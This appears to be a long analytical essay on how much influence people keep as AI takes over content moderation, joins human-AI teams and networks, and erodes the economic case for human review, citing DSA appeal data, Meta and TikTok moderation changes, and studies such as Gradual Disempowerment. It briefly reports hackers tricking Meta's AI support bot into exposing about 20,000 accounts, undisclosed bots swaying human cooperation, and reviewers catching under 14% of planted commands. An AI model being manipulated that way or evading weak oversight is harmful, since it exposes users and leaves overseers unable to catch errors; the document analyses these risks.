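The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where users contest wrong and correct removals equally often. Users probably contest wrong removals more often, since someone who knowingly broke a rule has less reason to expect success. That would put the true error rate below 30%. But platforms also reject some valid complaints, which lowers the reversal rate. To measure the error rate properly, independent reviewers would need to examine random samples of both removals and posts left up.

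The share of decisions that users contest is also hard to calculate. At the current rate, platforms would submit about 15 billion statements in two years, and 165 million appeals would be about 1% of that. But sellers may rarely contest the removal of a product listing, and the counts of statements and appeals may not cover the same platforms.

The rate for social media seems to be much higher. In the second half of 2024, TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items in the EU after users contested their removal, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). That is about 7% of the 21.2 million items it removed in that period, though some may have come from earlier removals. Users must have contested more than 7%, because some challenges will have failed.

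However, an appeal does not guarantee that a person looks at the post. The Star reports that TikTok decides appeals in less than two hours, fast enough to help someone whose video is about the day's news. A well-staffed appeals team or a largely automated process could achieve that speed.

Evidence from users can make a review more useful, whoever carries it out. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made it too hard to report content and contest decisions. Users could not attach documents, such as proof that they owned a Facebook page. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta has since promised a text box for explanations and room for up to three files. It will also cut the number of clicks needed to report a post from between 11 and 20 to two. Meta has four months from 30 November 2026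 to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will review the files and what part automation will play. Her group has documented more than 700 complaints about Meta from across Europe this year, and she says account holders' efforts under the DSA were largely unsuccessful. People who contact a campaign group have usually failed to get help elsewhere, so these cases don't show how often appeals fail. But her question about the files is fair, and the commitments don't answer it.

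### Appeals outside the platform

Users who lose an appeal, or want to skip that step, can go to a certified dispute-settlement body under Article 21 of the DSA. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is independent of the platforms and free for users. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. They can therefore find that Instagram misapplied its nudity rule, but not that the rule itself is bad.

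Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which it was able to take on. By the end of March it had decided more than 10,200:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
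| Found for the user by default, without content from the platform | 7,378 | 72% |

When the centre's staff saw the content, they disagreed with 59% of the platforms' decisions (52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up). People choose which cases to submit, so these are not the platforms' error rates either. Three civil society groups that work on hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and such groups probably pick cases they expect to win. Still, the staff applied the platforms' own rules, so the results show that platforms leave a good number of clear violations online even after someone reports them.

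Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the platforms' apparent error rate to 88%, mostly because of cases in which nobody at the centre had seen the content. These decisions are evidence of how little influence an outside reviewer has when a platform doesn't cooperate, not of whether the platform was right. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100, or about 2%, of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send other information instead, such as the text of the user's profile.

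Winning a dispute may achieve little, because the centre's decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they can decline to follow the result. The centre has made more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three civil society groups, and it knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. The true number could be higher, because platforms do not consistently report what they did.

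Some complaints do succeed. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although it was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. The photographer had real influence over this one case, but it took about three months. The centre's cases take 65 days on average, by which time most posts have lost their audience.

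The centre may have more effect through the patterns it finds than through its decisions on individual posts. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, Muslims and other groups, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases it could examine. Most of these posts were in Slovak and had either got past automated filters or never been assessed. The centre passed examples to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. If regulators use these examples to make platforms improve their Slovak filters, a few hundred complaints could affect far more posts than the ones in dispute.

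### Replacing moderators

Companies are also changing who makes the initial moderation decisions. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for content enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, who employ many of its moderators. It promised to use the new systems widely only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It said people would continue to play a key part in the most important decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

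By June, the change looked faster. Meta was using AI for half of its review tasks and aimed to reach 90% by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Despite that headline, the percentages refer to tasks, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target of more than 90% applies to specific content formats.

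These tasks include work that Meta used to reserve for people. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the company is rerouting requests for human review to language models. These requests make up the human queue described above, where moderators have most of their influence. If AI's share of them rises from 50% to 90%, the number left for people falls by four-fifths.

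Some Meta employees think the change is going badly. In a Guardian report of 25 November 2026, they said the AI systems often misjudge nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their account of "skeleton teams" and of colleagues who tried to contact a team about a problem and found that the team no longer existed. They also said affected users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

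Meta disputes this. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when acting against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. In March it had reported larger gains on narrower tasks. For instance, it said that in early tests AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

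Neither side's evidence is very strong. The employees are anonymous, may fear for their jobs, and are more likely to hear about the AI's failures than its successes. Meta chose the tests and has a financial interest in the result. But an average improvement of 13% is compatible with what the employees describe. Suppose moderators make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language, and small languages account for one case in twenty. An AI that makes mistakes in 8% of cases in large languages and 22% in small ones would have an overall error rate of 8.7%, or 13% fewer mistakes. Speakers of the small languages would see more than twice as many mistakes as before.

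Meta could settle much of this by having judges review a random sample of cases in each language, without knowing whether a person or an AI made each decision, and publishing the error rates. A lower error rate would not address the employees' other complaint, that users can no longer reach anyone, because that complaint is about whether people can correct mistakes.

Using AI for account support has also carried risks. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human support staff fall for such tricks too, but an attacker who finds a weakness in a bot can exploit it thousands of times.

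TikTok has also cut its moderators. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the company had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023. Two years later it had 3,738, a fall of 41%. The total rose a little in the first half of 2026, so the cuts may have paused. These figures do not show whether moderation got worse, because TikTok changed what it counts as a removal over the same period and its accuracy figure may depend on who appeals.

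### Who still has influence

Moderators have lost the most influence. They decide a shrinking share of cases, and if companies train new systems on the judgements of other AI models, moderators will have less effect on how those systems behave. They are also losing the influence that comes from being able to withhold their work, because a strike would hurt a company much less when software handles 90% of the reviews.

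Executives and the staff who report to them still write the policies, choose the models and set the thresholds, and their influence over the rules has probably grown. When thousands of moderators applied a policy, its meaning depended partly on how they understood it, and they could object to an instruction or quietly interpret it leniently. A language model applies a new instruction everywhere at once. Meta says its community standards are not changing, but they can produce different results when a model interprets them. The people who write and test the model's instructions decide which results are acceptable.

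Users still have considerable influence over individual cases, at least while platforms keep reversing millions of decisions a year. That influence also depends on the company's cooperation, since the platform judges the first appeal and can ignore the outcome of the second. Users have almost no influence over the rules, except through regulators and groups like digiQ.

Regulators can strengthen users' position by changing the process, as the European Commission did with Meta's complaint form. They could also test whether the new form works. Suppose a regulator, with Meta's knowledge but without telling the reviewers, arranged for 200 wrongly suspended test accounts to appeal, 100 with a file proving the mistake and 100 without. If Meta restored 90 of the accounts with proof and 30 of those without, a person or a system would be taking the evidence into account. If it restored about 30 of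 each, uploading proof would make no difference, whether or not an employee had signed the decisions.

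## How much people add to mixed teams of humans and AI

Even if Meta's AI systems make fewer mistakes than its moderators, the company might do best by combining the two, because people may catch mistakes the AI misses. But people may also introduce more mistakes than they correct. Experiments on mixed teams have found both results.

Most of these experiments measure accuracy rather than influence, but the two are connected. If people make a team's results worse, its owner has a reason to stop listening to them.

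### Comparing a team with its better member

A human-AI team can beat a person working alone simply because the AI is good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compares each team with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

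On average, combinations of humans and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations outperformed the better of the two when that was the human (g = 0.46) and did worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

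| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The people judging hotel reviews therefore had plenty of influence over the decisions, but they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

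The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed an average loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an average gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for new experiments, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis as papers appear. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested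 the AI by itself. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes.

Comparing a team with its better member also makes the team look slightly worse than it is. An employer has to choose between a person and an AI before knowing how they will do, and the higher of two noisy scores is often partly luck. This bias can't explain why teams gained where people were stronger than the AI, because it applied there too.

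In the newer experiments, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. Most researchers had asked the person and the AI to do the same job.

Having a person and an AI do the same job can still help. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it 35% to 47% of the time after AI advice, depending on the physician. Physicians also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. To decide whether to use the physician, the AI or both, a hospital needs to know how often each is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same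 case.

### When a human estimate deserves weight

For numerical estimates, how much people add can be calculated exactly. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out how to combine two forecasts to minimize error.

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate next month's sales, and a company uses a weighted average of the two, giving the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. Let h and a be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the human and AI errors, and let r be the correlation between the errors. If neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the variance of the combined error, as set out in *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007), is

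w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Differentiating this with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the best human weight:

w = (a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

The table shows what this means for a person whose typical error is 10 units.

| AI error | Best human weight if r = 0.5 | Combined error | Best human weight if r = 0 | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 8.7 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
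| 6 | 0.08 | 5.96 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

The weight also directly measures the person's influence. If the person's estimate had been 10 units higher, the combined estimate would have been 10 × w units higher, or 0.8 units with an AI error of 6 and a correlation of 0.5. If the AI's error fell from 10 to 6, a company that cares only about accuracy would therefore cut the person's influence from a half to about a twelfth, even though the person is as accurate as before.

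The weight reaches zero when a = r × h. Beyond that point it becomes negative, as Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) also note in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. A negative weight means the company should move the AI's estimate slightly away from the person's. Few companies should try this, because it only works if they know the error sizes and the correlation well. Kim and colleagues explain that keeping weights between zero and one loses a little accuracy in theory but avoids much larger mistakes in practice. For the same reason, weights calculated from past errors often do worse than a plain average.

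But a plain average can also make predictions worse. If the human's typical error is 10, the AI's is 6, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, weighting them equally gives a typical error of 7, which is worse than using the AI alone. Something like this may have happened in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament in predicting how well new ventures would do. The combined predictions of the best human and the best model had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model achieved alone.

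A person can help the team as much by making different errors from the AI's as by making smaller ones. In the last row of the table, the AI's typical error is 5 and the person's is 10. If their errors were unrelated, the combined error would fall to about 4.5. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, the person would have to cut their typical error to about 5.4 to help as much.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect among AI models. The researchers, who work at the forecasting-system company Mantic, searched for the best mix of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the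 other. The test used only 113 questions and the results have no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

A person who is less accurate than every model can still improve a team, but so can an unusual model. Automation bias raises r, which reduces what people add.

The formula assumes that there is a right answer and that everyone is trying to find it. A hospital can't use it to decide how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, because neither preference is an error.

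### Chess teams

Chess is the best-known example of people improving a strong machine. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later credited their skill at directing the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

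Chess programs in 2005 were far better than people at calculating short sequences of moves but worse at long-term planning, so people and programs made different mistakes. The amateurs also ran several programs and decided what each should examine, a division of labour rather than a second opinion on every move.

That advantage has probably shrunk a great deal. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a freestyle event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. This is weak evidence even for 2014, because we don't know how many games each side played or against whom. Chess programs have since become much stronger. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, the top players now draw nearly all their games. It is hard to judge a person's contribution from a draw, because the program would probably have drawn unaided.

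A fair test would give two sides the same program, hardware and time, but put a person on only one of them. Games would start from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws. If the side with the person scored no better over several hundred games, that person would have almost no effect on the team's results.

### Diagnoses from people and AI

Medicine offers better recent evidence that people can add something to mixed teams. *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) used 2,133 written cases for which physicians had already supplied about 40,000 diagnoses. Five language models diagnosed the same cases, and software merged the answers into one ranked list. Groups that contained both physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups of only one kind.

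Hemmatian and colleagues cite this as a case where hybrid groups win because their members make different errors. When the models missed a diagnosis, a physician had often found it. Wisdom-of-the-crowd studies point the same way. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that mixed crowds of two to 16 members beat both human-only and AI-only crowds. The people were individually less accurate than the AIs but more varied.

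However, the physicians and models in Zöller and colleagues' study never interacted. The physicians answered before the models did, so they could not defer to them, and no physician could overrule a correct diagnosis. This may be why the study found a benefit where many experiments with a human decision-maker found a loss. The study shows that human judgements are useful to a network, but a hospital might not get the same benefit by showing physicians the AI's answer.

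The arrangement also leaves each physician with less authority than usual. Each contributes one list among several, and software sets its weight. The result would often change if most of the physicians changed their minds, but a single physician who was sure the group had made a mistake could do nothing about it.

### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting contests show what happens when machines become as good as people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers.

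The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 in the summer round, which is so small compared with the variation between questions that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The contest therefore no longer shows which team is better, though this does not prove that they are equally good.

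Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Team size did not make up for weaker members, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Other comparisons disagree about how well AI models forecast relative to people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Traders in a market keep reacting to one another, while each model answered once and independently, so the gap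 may reflect the traders' interaction as much as their skill.

None of these contests tested a mixed team. If the professionals and the bots have equally large errors, the combination formula gives each team half the weight, however correlated those errors are. The higher the correlation, the less averaging the two teams helps. It would reduce the typical error by 13% at r = 0.5, but by only 2.5% at r = 0.9.

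The professionals and the bots seem to make different errors. In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although some types had few questions. Metaculus could find out what people still add by averaging the two teams' existing forecasts and scoring the result.

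An older experiment suggests that giving AI models human forecasts would make them more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave two language models the median forecast of a human crowd, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Those models were much weaker than the bots of 2026, so people had more to add.

### Mixing people and AI in one network

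The diagnostic and forecasting studies combined answers that people and machines had produced separately. In a truly mixed network, members also respond to each other.

Shirado and Christakis (2017) ran one of the first large experiments on mixed groups of people and bots. They placed 4,000 people in 230 small networks, most of which had 17 people and three simple bots. Each member had to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' colours, but could see only those neighbours. Groups often got stuck because nobody wanted to give up a colour that suited their own position. When bots in central positions occasionally chose a colour at random, the typical group solved the problem in less than half the usual time. The bots also changed how people played with other people.

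This result was good for the participants, who all wanted a solution. It also shows that whoever designs and places three bots can change the behaviour of 17 people. The researchers chose to add useful noise, but someone with other aims could presumably have slowed the groups down.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a group word-guessing game. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and received a score for how close in meaning each guess was. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. A new player took each round and saw only the best guess so far. In mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or the model. The people did not know that some players might be machines.

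Mixed groups scored an average of 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini-only groups. Human-only groups started more slowly but had caught up with the mixed groups by the last rounds. Gemini agents on their own nearly always searched close to the hint, even when it was poor, so they got stuck. With people in the chain, the agents received better hints and their scores rose substantially (effect size d = 0.62). People's guesses became more varied in mixed groups, but their scores hardly changed (d = 0.03).

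The models did much worse without people, but part of what people contributed was simply being different from the models. When Li and colleagues mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and left people out, the score rose to 72.8, about a third of the improvement people had provided. Making the models' output more random did not help. A better model might search more widely on its own, making people less necessary.

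The researchers also gave the players the same goal. The experiment shows that people can improve a network's search, but it doesn't show whether they can change what the network is searching for.

### How opinions spread

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to study networks that have no agreed goal. The researchers arranged 25 positions in a square grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant in each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept, and rewrote it. A language model then classified each statement as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) so the researchers could follow opinions across the grid.

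The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of these values. It ended at 0.45 in a network of people, at an average of 0.36 in networks of Grok agents, and at 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok agents. But they ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

Lower polarisation doesn't necessarily show healthy human influence either. In the mixed network, all the negative opinions disappeared. People may have been persuaded, the agents may have rewritten the opposing statements until nothing was left of them, or both. Researchers could run the mixed network many times, with agents that lean towards the claim in half of the runs and against it in the other half. This would show how much the agents determine people's final opinions.

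Gaubert and colleagues ran the AI-only networks repeatedly. Average polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57 when one sentence in the instructions told agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's likely view. Each participant can rewrite one statement, but this result suggests that the person who writes the instructions has rule-setting influence over every agent.

### Committed minorities

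A small group that refuses to compromise can sometimes change what everyone else does. Centola and colleagues (2018) had people in online groups repeatedly pair up and try to agree on a name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added members who always used a different one. When these new members made up about a quarter of the group, they could overturn the convention. Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with language-model agents, and Hemmatian and colleagues report that these populations behaved almost exactly as the human groups did. The agents also developed strong shared preferences for some names, although they showed no such preference individually.

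Neither experiment mixed people with AI agents, so it is not known whether a committed minority of a quarter would be enough in a hybrid network. If it were, whoever controls the agents would have an advantage, because they could copy an agent instead of persuading people to join the minority. Adding 34 identical agents to a forum of 100 people would make the agents a quarter of the members.

People might resist if they knew which members were machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played a repeated game of trust with a person or a bot. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only while the partners did not know they were playing with a bot. The experiment used pairs, so the result may not carry over to groups, but it is still a reason for caution about the word-guessing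 and red-meat experiments, in which people were not told which messages came from an AI.

### Tests of Rosenberg's method

Rosenberg's claim that large groups can become superintelligent while people stay in control needs evidence from mixed groups of this kind. The main published tests that Rosenberg describes are these:

| Task | People per group | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gumballs in a jar | about 240 | Individuals; combined survey answers | 12% error, against 55% and 25% |
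| IQ test | 35 | Median member; combined individual answers | IQ of 128, against 100 and 115 |
| Brainstorming | 75 | One large chat room | Most participants preferred the new method |
| Fantasy baseball | 25 | Members' own average results | 73rd percentile, against 50th |

Rosenberg's company makes the software and took part in the research. Outside researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked on the IQ and brainstorming studies, but none of the four studies was done solely by people with no stake in the method.

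The gumball and IQ studies have useful controls. In the gumball study, combining survey answers cut the error from 55% to 25%, and conversation then halved the remaining error. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from having many people. The further gain from conversation is good evidence that connecting small discussions can help a large group of people. However, both studies tested human groups with AI messengers.

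Only the baseball study included contributor agents. Once a week for ten weeks, groups of 25 fans chose a team of players within a fixed budget while agents supplied statistics. Of the participants, 87% agreed that this information strengthened their decisions. The chapter reports no comparison with similar groups without agents, with the members' individual choices combined, or with an AI choosing alone. The fans might have reached the 73rd percentile without the agents, since groups often beat their average member.

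The most important gap is the lack of an AI-only comparison. Rosenberg's standard requires a group to outperform its AI members too, and the combinations in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews did not do so on average. Language models can answer IQ questions and choose baseball players, so this comparison would be easy to run.

A test of control would need a task without a right answer. Suppose 40 groups each divide a health budget between cities and rural areas. The researchers ask most people in half the groups to favour cities, and most people in the other half to favour rural areas. Separately, they choose at random which side the contributor agents' facts support. If switching the people's priority moves 30% of the budget and switching the agents' facts moves 5%, the people have more control over the decision. The reverse result would mean the agents have more control, even if every participant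 reports feeling heard.

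## Competitive pressure to remove human review

Even if the people in groups like Rosenberg's turn out to control them, whoever runs such a group may later find that it works faster or costs less without people. Much of the influence described so far exists because companies and governments still need people's work, or because checking a machine's decisions is still worth the cost, and both could change.

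### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system plotting to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
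3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already profit from some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Losses of influence in one system cause losses in the others.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

The second step describes participation-based influence, which people have because companies and governments need them. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but it would not have that worry with obedient machines.

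Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as evidence. These states live on income such as oil revenue, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception, because it remained a democracy after it found oil, but it also continued to tax its citizens heavily and so still depended on them.

Competition turns the third step from a possibility into a threat. A company that insists on strict human oversight may be slower and more expensive than rivals that give it up. Investors may also prefer businesses that can grow by copying software instead of training staff. And people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave fewer people who could review the work.

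People could lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects different values from that of people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person.

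Kulveit and colleagues argue that the problem would only move if the state made up for losses in the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to shape policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

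*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral inside institutions. Managers who see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck delegate more decisions, people get worse at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the results.

If these arguments are right, competition will reduce human review, but they don't show how quickly. They also mostly concern AI that can replace people in nearly every role. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the change with figures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

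### When review is worth its cost

An invented example shows the pressure on a single company. Suppose 0.1% of its AI's decisions cause $10,000 of harm each, an average of $10 per decision. Having a person review each decision costs $2, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. Review therefore prevents an average of $5 of harm per decision, a net gain to society of $3.

But suppose the company bears only 30% of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Review then saves it $1.50 a decision and costs it $2. If the company drops review, it gains 50 cents a decision, while everyone else suffers an extra $3.50 of harm.

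In general, review pays for the company if

company's share of harm × error rate × harm per error × detection rate > cost of review

| | Value to the company | Cost | Does the company keep review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $1.50 | $2 | No |
| Company bears 50% of the harm | $2.50 | $2 | Yes |
| Review costs $1 | $1.50 | $1 | Yes |
| Company bears 50%, reviewers catch 30% | $1.50 | $2 | No |
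| Company bears 100%, reviewers catch 15% | $1.50 | $2 | No |

Stricter liability raises the company's share of the harm, and in this example review starts to pay once that share exceeds 40%.

Sorting the cases, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, makes review cheaper. Suppose software picks out a tenth of the decisions, including 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewing only those costs 20 cents per decision overall, plus the cost of the software, and still catches 40% of the harm. This saves the company $1.20 a decision, so it has a reason to keep its reviewers even if the law doesn't change.

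A falling detection rate can undo these gains. A company that bears half of the harm keeps its reviewers only if they catch more than 40% of harmful decisions. If they catch less than 20%, review isn't worth its $2 cost even to society as a whole. Rates this low are realistic, since Anthropic's paid testers blocked under 14% of planted commands. A company can also lower the rate itself. If it saves money by giving reviewers less time, they catch fewer errors and are no longer worth keeping when the company sets its next budget.

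If a law required review, the company would have a reason to buy the cheapest kind. Suppose a one-second approval costs a cent and catches no errors. It would still satisfy a rule that only requires a signature, and would leave the company 49 cents better off per decision than real review would, or $490,000 a year at a million decisions. If a regulator had a 10% chance of detecting the sham each year, the fine would have to exceed $4.9 million to remove the incentive.

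Sometimes a company is right to drop review. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.02%, the average harm without review would be $2 per decision. The same reviewers would cost $2 per decision and prevent only $1 of that harm. The company should still check a sample of decisions, because otherwise it might not notice if the error rate rose again.

### The delegation-verification dilemma

The company in this example would make the same choice whatever its competitors did. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) examines how people who use AI affect one another's choices.

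The players are the users, not the AI systems. Each user can work out the reasons for an answer before accepting it, develop the answer with the AI over several rounds, audit it before use, check it only when the stakes are high, or accept it by default. Users switch strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, which errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes. Those who care most about output tend to settle on accepting by default, partly because mistakes are harder to notice in fluent, confident answers.

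For groups, Hila reduces the choice to responsible use, which includes checking where necessary, and delegation for maximum output. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

T > R > P > S

A user gets T for delegating while the other user checks, R if both check, P if both delegate, and S for checking while the other delegates.

The review example takes this form if errors spread between companies. Suppose that when one of two companies drops review, $1 of the extra $3.50 of harm falls on the other, perhaps because it relies on the first company's data. Compared with both companies reviewing, each company's payoff per decision is:

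| | Other company reviews | Other company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | 0 (R) | −$1.00 (S) |
| Company drops review | +$0.50 (T) | −$0.50 (P) |

Each company gains 50 cents by dropping review, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each ends up 50 cents worse off than if both had kept it.

Hila describes three stable outcomes. In "delegation lock-in", careful users start accepting answers by default because they cannot keep up with a majority who already do. In "stratified assurance", enough users keep checking to prevent this. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions use rewards and penalties to enforce rules on how people use AI and document their work.

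Hila explains lock-in by adapting a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies can win a market:

U(n) = P(n) / C + r × n

Here U is the payoff from delegating, n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the gain from working the same way as others. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results. Lock-in can still occur if r is large enough to outweigh the loss of quality.

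For example, suppose quality falls steadily from 100 to 50 as n, the percentage of users who delegate, rises from 0 to 100, with C = 5 and r = 0.3. The payoff from delegating then doubles from 20 to 40, even though quality halves. Suppose also that checking keeps quality at 100 but takes 8 units of effort, and that users who check gain from one another at the same rate. The payoff from checking is then 42.5 if everyone checks, but 12.5 if only one user does. Once more than 45% of users delegate, delegating has the higher payoff, so the remaining users have a reason to switch.

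With these numbers, checking is the better choice as long as most others check, so the formula does not describe a prisoner's dilemma. A shared standard could therefore sustain itself if enough people adopted it early. In a prisoner's dilemma, agreeing on a standard is not enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs through liability or penalties. Hila accepts that real situations mix the two problems, but the mix matters a lot for policy.

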